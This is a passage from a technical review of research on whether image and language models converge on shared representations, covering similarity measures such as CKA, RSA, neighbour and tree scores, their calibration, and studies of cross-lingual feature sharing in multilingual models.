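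An extension of the proof allows each scene to have many photographs and descriptions, provided that the two observations in each training pair are independent. The network then doesn't represent the viewpoint of a photograph or the wording of a caption, because the two observations don't share them. If a pair consists of two crops of one photograph, the network may also represent the viewpoint, which no caption can match. The proof still assumes that every observation is enough to identify the scene, so it doesn't cover captions that fit many different scenes.

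Balestriero and LeCun also repeated the test on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts describing the same scene, scored 0.184 with DINOv2. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. Training on the encoder's texts by next-token prediction gave only 0.111, so the choice of texts doesn't explain the encoder's advantage. The advantage seems to come from knowing which texts describe the same scene, which ordinary text doesn't indicate. Increasing scale is therefore not the only way to achieve alignment, and it may not be a good way.

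### Matching without pairs

If two models arrange the same things in the same way, we should be able to match their contents without knowing which items correspond. Someone with two unlabelled maps of the same towns, drawn at different angles, could line them up using only the distances between towns. Matching items this way is a harder test than comparing kernels, which requires the correct pairs from the start.

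Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's from two sets of a million passages each, with no passage in common. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. The translator is also penalized if translating a vector there and back changes it, or if translation changes the similarities between vectors.

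Jha and colleagues tested each translation by looking for the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the closest candidate was correct 82–100% of the time, whereas untranslated vectors almost never matched. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, accuracy for these pairs fell to 1–60%. Training was also unreliable, with only 3 of 15 attempts on one pair of unrelated models succeeding within a fixed number of training rounds. The published figures come from the best of several attempts.

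Jha and colleagues call the idea behind vec2vec the strong Platonic representation hypothesis, but it is narrower than the original in one respect, because it covers only models with the same modality and training objective. They had less success translating to and from CLIP's text vectors, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures with words. They averaged an image model's vectors over all the photographs in a category, such as cats, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming it. If $X_{ij}$ is the distance between image categories $i$ and $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ the distance between two category names, the task is to find the matching $\pi$ that minimises

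$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(X_{ij}-Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\bigr)^2.$$

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. With DINOv2, the best matching was up to 80% correct on one set of ten everyday categories and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

Two features of these tests made matching easier. First, averaging over a category requires labels to identify which photographs belong together. When Schnaus and colleagues let an algorithm group the photographs instead, the best accuracy was 51.1%. Second, for larger problems, they used the correct answers to select categories that the two models already arranged alike. Matching worked well for many of these selections with fewer than 40 categories, but got worse with more. The results show that image and language models arrange broad categories such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes similarly, but not that this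 holds for most of what they represent.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) removed the need for categories in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which started with unpaired photographs and captions. They divided each set into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities, and used the matches to find a single rotation from one space to the other. They then measured the share of wrong captions that ended up closer to a photograph than its own caption. Across 21 pairs of models the average was 15.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP. vec2vec was generally close to guessing on the same task. The rotation usually matched the type of scene and the broad kind of object but not the details.

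Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this by pooling several image models into one space and several language models into another. This cut the average share of wrong captions that came closer than the right one from 14.6% to 1.0%. By their standard, matching models one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while pooling failed in none. The pooled spaces were also more alike than the spaces of any single image model and language model, which suggests that pooling partly cancels out the quirks of individual models. Both studies relied mainly on everyday photographs with captions written to describe them, but most text describes nothing visible.

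### Whole spaces and single features

None of these results shows that two models have the same features. A kernel contains only the similarities between items, and rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged. Suppose one model represents a spider as (1, 0) and a web as (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. A second model, with both vectors rotated by 45 degrees, represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The dot product is still zero and the kernels are identical, but only the first model has a neuron that responds to spiders and not webs. Random starting weights may therefore make a network's units arbitrary, as Barsalou argued, without making the relations between its patterns of activation arbitrary.

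Matching kernels are better evidence for shared directions than for shared neurons. If two kernels are exactly the same, some rotation turns one model's vectors into the other's, so every direction in the first model has a counterpart in the second that gives the same value for every item. But a neighbour score of 0.16 is far from an exact match. Two models could reach that score by separating animals from buildings and sport from food, without either having a direction for spiders.

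Evidence about single features has to come from methods that look for them, such as sparse autoencoders and other dictionary methods. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that these methods also assume that the underlying representation is sparse, with only a few elements active at once. Huh and colleagues cite one study of individual units, in which Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of image models, but that study did not include language models. Alignment between an image model and a language model also cannot show that a single feature represents both pictures and words, since each network receives only one of the two.

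## How much convergence survives stricter measurement

When Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models, the highest neighbour score was only 0.16 out of 1. Three studies from 2026 examine what that agreement consists of. They measure different things, which is why their conclusions appear to conflict.

Two older measures cover every pair of items, not only the closest ones. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' kernels, the tables of dot products between items, after subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors. If $K$ is the image model's table and $L$ the language model's, the standard linear version is

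$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if one similarity table is a multiple of the other. Large entries dominate the sums, so CKA mainly reflects the broad contrasts along which items vary most.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all the pairs from most to least similar in each model and correlates the two rankings. In the made-up example, the spider, crab, web, cat and dog form ten pairs. The spider and the crab are the second most similar pair among the pictures but only joint fifth among the captions. The RSA score is 0.61. Every pair's rank counts equally, even when it depends on a tiny difference in similarity.

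### Why unrelated models can look alike

Gröger and colleagues show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA can be high for models with unrelated representations. Suppose two models assign each of $n$ items a random vector of $d$ numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In each model's kernel, an item's dot product with itself is about $d$, while its dot product with any other is a random number of typical size $\sqrt d$.

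In the top line of the formula, the $n$ self-similarities contribute about $d^2$ each, and the other products roughly cancel. In the bottom line nothing cancels, because every entry is squared. The result is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

When $d$ is much smaller than $n$, this is close to $d/n$, the rate of growth that Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 items, two random models would score about 0.5 if their vectors had 1,024 numbers, and about 0.89 if they had 8,192, the widest in Huh and colleagues' comparison. The score rises because random vectors in a wide space are almost at right angles to each other, so each table contains little except every item's similarity to itself, which is the same in any model.

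Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, so their CKA scores would rise with size even if their representations grew no more alike. The problem also affects related models. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple mathematical model of two representations that share a signal, that CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows and the number of items stays fixed, however weak the signal is.

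The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on vector length. In simulations with unrelated vectors, RSA also stayed near zero.

Searching over layers for the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did, inflates all of these measures, because the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of about $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers is at most

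$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models offer 1,600, which raises the second term by about 22%. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high a score can get when captions no longer belong to their pictures:

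1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions among the pictures, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

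A CKA score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 drops to 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 drops only to 0.14.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The unbiased version of CKA leaves out each item's similarity to itself, and the Procrustes score measures how closely one model's vectors can be rotated onto the other's.

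| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both the global and the local measures tested. But the tendency for better language models to be more similar to image models mostly disappeared on the global measures. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern.

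Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which items are near which. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

The contrast between local and global measures is less clear than this suggests. Koepke and colleagues applied the same calibration to RSA, which compares every pair of items. Among 19 older language models, performance on a test of common sense explained 60% of the variation in the calibrated RSA score, and skill at predicting Wikipedia text explained 69%. At least one global measure therefore still tracks capability, so CKA may lose the trend more because of how it works than because it covers the whole set.

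Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. They base this on a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, which found no agreement after calibration. But before calibration, this version gave scores near 1 to almost any two models. It probably measured little beyond each item's similarity to itself, and if so, it could have missed agreement that was there.

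### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues point out that in such a small collection, the nearest item may not be very near. If a collection has only two pictures of cars, an image model and a language model will probably both pair them. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a different item whose caption mentions the same make and model, even though both are good matches.

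To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and drew the neighbours from larger collections of up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the wider web. They compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

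A score of 0.008 is far above chance, but it amounts to about one shared neighbour for every 12 or 13 queries. Among the displayed examples, most matches that survived in the larger collections were near-duplicate pictures that the filtering had missed. Agreement stayed roughly constant when measured over the closest 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 of 15 million items.

Any score based on a fixed number of neighbours might fall as a collection gets more crowded, so pairs of models with the same modality serve as a control in the same test. As the collection grew to 1 million, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes continued to agree on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time. For two DINOv2 models, the figure stayed between 35% and 45%. Same-modality scores at most halved, whereas the score between images and text fell by a factor of about 50.

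This control is good but imperfect, because two language models receive the same caption, while a picture and its caption contain different information. Some of the fall in scores could therefore come from what captions leave out. Koepke and colleagues checked this by having Google's Gemini describe the million Wikipedia pictures in about 500 words each. Scores were higher with these descriptions but still fell as the collection grew. They also fell with other image and language models, and in smaller tests that paired text with video or sound.

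When agreement was measured over only 10 neighbours in the larger collection of a million, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. The trend returned when the measure covered the closest 1%, or 10,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in the calibration study was already coarse, because it was measured over the closest 1% of a sparse collection. This seems right, and it means that the Aristotelian hypothesis so far concerns broad neighbourhoods.

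Low neighbour scores are also hard to interpret because the measure assumes that each picture has one correct caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. When they increased the number of images per caption from one to 12, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because each image's nearest neighbours were now other images of the same caption. On the same data, RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 and CKA between 0.63 and 0.66. The neighbour score can therefore drop without any change in how similarly two models arrange things overall.

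### Newer language models

To test whether alignment keeps rising as language models improve, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the neighbour scores of 19 older language models, then checked how well it predicted the scores of 36 newer ones. They used the statistic

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's alignment with DINOv2, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the newer models' average. A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that the line did worse than simply guessing the average every time.

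On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models scored better on these tests than older ones but did not align better with DINOv2. The trend partly continued on the two tests closest to the models' original training, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 for common sense and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text. With calibrated RSA and CKA, the trend did not continue on any of the six tests, and smoothed curves through all 55 models also levelled off.

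The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. Instruction tuning of the language models does not explain it, since newer models without such tuning also departed from the trend line. But the newest language models in the study are open models from 2025, and all the image models are from the DINOv2 family. If alignment rises only when image models improve too, this test would not detect the rise.

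### Longer captions and finer distinctions

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose pictures are sorted into 1,000 categories, to test how much of the disagreement comes from missing detail. They used Gemini to write captions ranging from a single sentence to more than 1,000 words. They then compared the agreement between images and text with a ceiling, the agreement between two good image models. Measured by RSA, this ceiling was about 0.95 for models in the same family and 0.82 for models in different families.

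Agreement improved with caption length only up to about 100–250 words, where it reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA but 51–58% on RSA. The two differ because broad contrasts dominate CKA, while RSA counts every ranking equally.

Koepke and colleagues also reduced each model's vectors to the few directions along which the pictures varied most. With only three directions, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. Those other directions also carried information, because adding them brought each model steadily closer to its own full ranking and hardly lowered the agreement between two image models. Most of what DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have in common therefore lies in a few broad contrasts.

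Koepke and colleagues infer that the gap remains because both kinds of model represent fine distinctions but organise them differently. Missing information may also contribute, because the researchers represent each caption by the average of its token vectors, and averaging over hundreds of tokens could blur the details that longer captions add. Language models agree closely with one another at every caption length, but this does not rule out blurring, since they would also agree if averaging blurred the same details in all of them.

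Differences between pictures in the same category don't explain most of the disagreement between images and text. When the researchers ranked only pairs of pictures from the same category, agreement between images and text reached 77–85% of the ceiling. When they averaged the pictures in each category and ranked pairs of categories, the score was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Both results are better than the 51–58% for the full ranking, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the gap is largest where the structure is finest.

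A likely explanation is that almost all pairs in the full ranking come from different categories. With 15 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same category. The models may agree that spiders are more like crabs than aeroplanes, and roughly agree on which spider pictures are alike. They seem to agree less on whether a particular picture of a spider on a leaf is closer to a picture of a beetle on a leaf or to one of a crab on sand.

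Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language overlap but do not match. They compare each modality to an *Umwelt*, the biologist von Uexküll's term for the world as one species perceives it. A tick perceives mostly differences in warmth, while a bat perceives mostly echoes. On this view, a high similarity score between an image model and a language model shows that one can be partly translated into the other, but not that they are approaching a common form.

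### Which items are related and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) disputes the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. The calibration study compared a local measure of which items are related with global measures of how similar they are. These measures differ in both scale and the kind of agreement they capture, and either difference could have made the trend disappear. The paper separates the two by measuring both kinds of agreement at both scales.

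They needed a global measure that, like the neighbour score, ignores the size of distances. Their solution uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. To build one, we link the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that the existing links already connect. For $n$ items the tree always has $n-1$ links. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the two models' trees, the score is the proportion of links they have in common,

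$$\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

Two models can produce the same tree even if they place the items at different distances. In the five-item example, the pictures give the links cat–dog, spider–crab and spider–web, then spider–cat, which ties with crab–dog. The captions give the same four links, so the score is 1 if we break the tie in favour of spider–cat. But the similarity between the spider and the crab is 0.60 for the pictures and only 0.30 for the captions.

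To bring distances in, You and colleagues gave each common link a weight,

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $t$ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. They weighted common neighbours in the same way. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $t$ is 1, 0.39 when $t$ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when $t$ is 0.01.

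They tested 204 pairs of image and language models on the usual 1,024 pictures and calibrated every score by shuffling. When the scores ignored distances, larger models generally agreed more on both neighbours and trees. The table shows how the correlation between a language model's size and its score changed as they required closer agreement on distances. The correlations are averages within families of language models.

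| Tolerance $t$ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained | Correlation with size, neighbours | Correlation with size, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores fall partly because of the method, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The retained percentages are about what we would expect if the lengths of common links differed by some 15% on average, which is not a large difference. The weaker correlation with size is more informative, because reducing every score by the same proportion would not change the correlation. It suggests that as language models get larger, they group items more like image models do, but the distances between items become similar much less consistently.

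The strictest settings deserve little weight. When $t$ is 0.0001, a link hardly counts unless its two lengths differ by at most a few hundredths of a percent, and most such matches must be due to chance. At the more reasonable setting of 0.1, the result also depends on which model is made larger. When it was the image model, the correlation between size and the neighbour score fell only from 0.76 to 0.71.

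It is also unclear how global the tree is. Across the 204 pairs of models, the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968, so they may measure much the same thing. A tree has to join distant clusters, but each join needs only one link, so most links can run between close neighbours. You et al. acknowledge this and call the tree global only because it connects the whole set.

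The RSA results give their argument better support. RSA compares the order of distances across all pairs and ignores their size, and its trend among the older language models remained after calibration. We would expect this if what matters is whether a measure uses the order or the size of distances, rather than whether it is local or global.

### What each measure establishes

You et al. used the original 1,024 pictures, so their results do not show what happens in a larger collection. The findings of the three studies are compatible when each is interpreted in terms of what that study measured.

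| Measure | Question | Answer for images and text |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Do the models have the same broad contrasts? | Largely, but calibration removes much of the trend with capability |
| RSA | Do they rank all pairs of items alike? | Partly, at a little over half the level of two image models on ImageNet |
| Neighbour score, closest 1% | Do they put items in similar broad neighbourhoods? | To a modest extent, and more so in better models until recently |
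| Neighbour score, 10 out of millions | Do they pick the same closest items? | Hardly ever |
| Tree score | Do they join up the whole set with the same links? | To some extent, and more so in larger models |
| Weighted scores | Are the common links equally long? | Roughly, with a weaker trend as the test gets stricter |

Image models and language models thus agree on which items belong to the same broad group but often disagree on which items are most alike. Their representations also became more similar for a while as the models improved, but this trend seems to have slowed or stopped. This is good evidence against full convergence on a single representation, at least in the models tested so far. The remaining similarity is substantial and still needs explaining, since models that never received each other's kind of data need not have agreed even on the broad groups.

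### Coarse agreement and concepts

The models' failure to agree on nearest neighbours among millions of items matters less if the question is only whether they have the same concepts. The concept SPIDER groups many different animals and ignores most of the differences between them, so two people can share it and still disagree about which of a thousand spider photographs most resembles a given one. To share the concept, they need to agree on what counts as a spider, and perhaps on how spiders relate to scorpions, webs and fear. Models may disagree about individual pictures because of everything else they represent, such as backgrounds, poses and turns of phrase.

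By this standard, the most relevant result is the score of 0.79 for the arrangement of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It suggests that DINOv2, which was trained without captions or labels, relates categories to one another much as a language model does. However, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to decide which pictures to average, so the result shows that the models relate categories similarly when people have already defined them, but not that either model's representations would divide into the same categories without those labels.

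Models can also agree on broad distinctions without sharing everyday concepts. The three directions that gave the best agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA might separate animals from artefacts, or indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but they could not provide a separate direction for each of a thousand categories. Two models can agree on the closest 1% of a collection because both put spiders among small animals, even if neither distinguishes a spider from a scorpion. Much of the measured convergence may therefore involve categories broader than everyday concepts, while the comparisons among millions of items test distinctions much finer than those concepts.

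Alignment between image and text models also varies from picture to picture, which an average score conceals. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the vectors of four image models into a common arrangement and measured how far apart the models placed each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. For some image models, including DINOv2, alignment with text was up to twice as high for the pictures the four models agreed on most as for those they agreed on least. Hosseini and colleagues did not identify what the pictures the models agreed on most have in common. If each showed a single, easily named thing, that would suggest convergence is strongest where people have a ready concept.

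Coarse agreement establishes that pictures and text, without any pairing between them, can each lead a network to divide the world into similar broad categories. But even perfect agreement on categories would not determine the format of the two models' representations. It also would not make those representations interchangeable, since even features that one model uses in both German and French are not always interchangeable.

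## How shared statistics can produce the same features

Image models and language models form similar broad categories without processing each other's data. A deflationary argument explains both this similarity and the shared features inside single models without assuming that networks have concepts in a neutral code. Spiders, webs and flies occur together in the world, so photographs, English sentences and French sentences have similar patterns of co-occurrence. Any network that learns these patterns will arrange its representations similarly. A network with limited capacity can then save space by using one direction for both "spider" and "araignée".

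A network that shares features between two languages could need far fewer directions. Two separate sets of 10,000 features need 20,000 directions, while a common set needs 10,000 plus a few to record the language. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't keep even 10,000 directions at right angles, so each extra one adds interference. Sharing also speeds up learning, because every English sentence about spiders improves a direction that the network also uses for French.

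Co-occurrence and limited capacity explain different things. Suppose the English words have vectors $e_i$, their French translations have vectors $f_i$, and the statistics of the two languages match perfectly, so that

$$e_i\cdot e_j=f_i\cdot f_j.$$

Rotating one language's vectors changes none of these products, so the vector for "araignée" could point in the same direction as the one for "spider" or at right angles to it. Matching statistics give the two sets of vectors the same shape, but something else, such as limited capacity, has to make the network align them.

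### Where sharing can come from

Shared features can also come from sources other than shared statistics. A training objective can impose sharing directly, as CLIP's loss does by rewarding similar vectors for a picture and its caption. The training data can also link inputs, as translated web pages do.

| Source of sharing | What connects the inputs | How researchers can remove it |
|---|---|---|
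| Pairing in the training objective | A reward for representing matching inputs alike | Train only on predicting words or pixels |
| Translations and mixed-language text | Documents that contain both languages | Filter those documents out |
| Structural similarity | Nothing except similar patterns in each kind of input | Shuffle or reverse the words |

The deflationary argument relies on structural similarity. Most controlled experiments on it use languages, because researchers can invent a language that differs from English in exactly one way but can't do the same for vision.

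### Multilingual BERT and invented languages

BERT is a transformer that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Its multilingual version learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with no training objective that linked the languages. Yet researchers could train it on a task in one language and use it for the same task in another. An obvious explanation was that many languages share names, numbers and fragments of words, and that these link the languages in the model.

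*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested two models on finding names in text. An English-only BERT scored close to zero on languages written in other scripts. Multilingual BERT scored 40–70% even for pairs of languages with almost no vocabulary in common.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the overlap completely. They created "Fake-English" by replacing each character in English text with an otherwise unused one, and trained BERT on Fake-English and one real language. They then trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the real language. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives about 33.

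| Test language | Ordinary English | Fake-English | Fake-English, words shuffled in both languages | Fake-English, test language reduced to random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |

Common vocabulary therefore contributed very little. The random words in the last column kept their normal frequencies but not their normal co-occurrences, and almost all transfer disappeared. Shuffling the words within each sentence destroyed most of the grammar but preserved which words occurred together, and much of the transfer remained. The deflationary argument predicts this pattern. The result depends on the task, though, since shuffling reduced the score for finding names in Hindi from 62.9 to 2.9. Shuffling probably also made the model worse at each language separately, so the losses don't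 isolate word order's contribution to sharing.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, also found that removing shared vocabulary lowered accuracy on the same task by only about one point. Accuracy fell far more, by about 30 points on average, when they gave each language its own word vectors and its own copy of the first six of eight layers. For Russian and Chinese, it fell almost to chance. They also trained a separate BERT for each language and found that a rotation aligned the models' representations fairly well. They proposed that a model learns similar shapes for different languages and saves capacity by aligning them, which is the deflationary argument in brief.

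### Does limited capacity cause sharing?

If networks share features between languages because they lack room for separate ones, a bigger network should share less. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested this by training a very small BERT and one twelve times wider on the New Testament in English and a fake copy of English. Their score averages how often a word or sentence is closest to its counterpart in the other language, with 1 meaning perfect matching.

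| Change to the training | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position codes for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate position codes, separate special markers, no random words from the other language | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The larger network shared less, and it shared almost nothing when the languages had separate position codes. But it also had a lower learning rate, which could account for some of the difference. K and colleagues, who trained on far more text, found that more parameters improved transfer. Sharing may depend on a network's capacity relative to the amount of data.

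Dufter and Schütze also reversed the word order of every sentence in the fake language. Reversal doesn't change which words occur together, yet the score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. The effect was weaker with real text, where reversing German reduced English-to-German transfer on the sentence-pair task from 57% to 41%. Similar co-occurrences are evidently not enough for two languages to share features in BERT. The network must also be able to process both languages with the same steps.

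The capacity explanation fits autoregressive models, which predict the next token, less well. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained such models on two copies of English with separate vocabularies. With equal amounts of each copy, the average cosine similarity between a token and its counterpart in the other copy was 0.02, so the copies hardly aligned. The model predicted each copy slightly worse than a model trained on that copy alone. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the model performed on the rarer copy as if it had trained on more than twice as much of that copy's data.

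Ten equally common copies also helped one another, which Schäfer and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. But the benefit of a dominant copy grew with model size, and it should have shrunk if limited capacity were the only cause. The researchers also measured how training on a sentence would change the weights. The changes for a sentence and its counterpart in the other copy were much more similar with one dominant copy than with two equal copies. Sharing may therefore depend more on whether learning one language happens to help with the other early in training than on how much spare capacity the network has. For English and French, Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that imbalance causes sharing.

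*When Meanings Meet* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that networks first store concepts separately and later merge them to save space. It patched concepts from other languages into a multilingual model at successive stages of training. The patches worked early on, and language-specific concept spaces did not clearly come before shared ones. But sharing appeared late in Dufter and Schütze's small models, so the order may depend on the model.

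### The same shape without shared knowledge

The most direct test of whether similar statistics produce shared knowledge comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They mixed invented facts into the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted the equation

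$$\text{accuracy in A}=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much an exposure in language B is worth to someone asking in language A. If an exposure in A adds 0.05 percentage points and one in B adds 0.001, the ratio is 2%.

For two copies of English with separate tokens, the ratio was −2.6%, effectively zero. It stayed near zero in a model with 7 billion parameters, and also when both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts. The vectors for the two copies had similar shapes, and a linear map could largely align them, but matching tokens did not lie close together. The network stored what it learned from each copy separately, even though the statistics were identical and sharing would have saved as much space as possible. The rotation argument had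 not ruled out this result.

Forcing the twins to share half of each token's vector raised the ratio to 82.7%. Starting them with identical vectors gave a lower ratio, 78.6%, because training drove the vectors apart. For English and Arabic, the ratio was only 0.9%, and adding a loss that rewarded similar activations for translations raised it to 2.5%. Even an objective that pairs translations can therefore make their representations more alike without letting the model use in one language what it learned in the other.

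These results are hard to reconcile with K and colleagues' finding that skills transferred almost perfectly between English and Fake-English. The tests differ, since comparing two sentences is a different skill from remembering a fact. BERT also had several of the conditions that Dufter and Schütze found help languages share, including random words from the other language. Gaber and colleagues' ordinary bilingual models predicted text slightly better than models trained on one language's half of the data, so the languages did share something, though not the facts.

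### Translations in the training data

Real training text contains some of the links that invented languages lack. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed every document that mixed English with French, German or Spanish, about 2% of the text, and trained new models on the rest. Translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on the standard BLEU scale. Restoring only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that switched languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

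Without mixed documents, the share of sentences closest to their own translations at layer 12 of 24 barely changed, from 93.7% to 92.5%, but the share for single words fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. A model could still convey roughly what a sentence said but might translate "kids" as the German for "family". Structural similarity seems to be enough to align whole sentences, while translations help align individual words. This weakens the case for treating aligned sentences as evidence of a shared concept for each word.

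In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained models on English and Finnish, varying the share of text paired with its translation from 0% to 5%. The two languages ended up about equally aligned in all the models, although the paired text may have sped up alignment early in training. However, every model took at least 5% of its text from the same collection of translations, so the 0% model may still have been trained on many sentences and their translations separately. Some translated pages may also have passed through the language filters.

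Other researchers give a larger role to text that switches between languages. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) calls such text key to multilingual ability. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that training on it aligned English, Dutch and Chinese, particularly across scripts, and that the alignment lasted through later training on single-language documents. Both studies added artificial switching, whereas Shao and colleagues removed the small amount that occurs naturally, and did so only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Mixed text can evidently create alignment, but aligning languages that share a script seems to require little of it.

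### Models that never shared anything

Training a separate model on each language removes both the pairing and the pressure to save room. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such models for nine languages. English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' training text. For each pair of models, the researchers used several thousand translated sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. The rotation then matched 88.7% of new sentences with their translations, compared with 0.2% without it.

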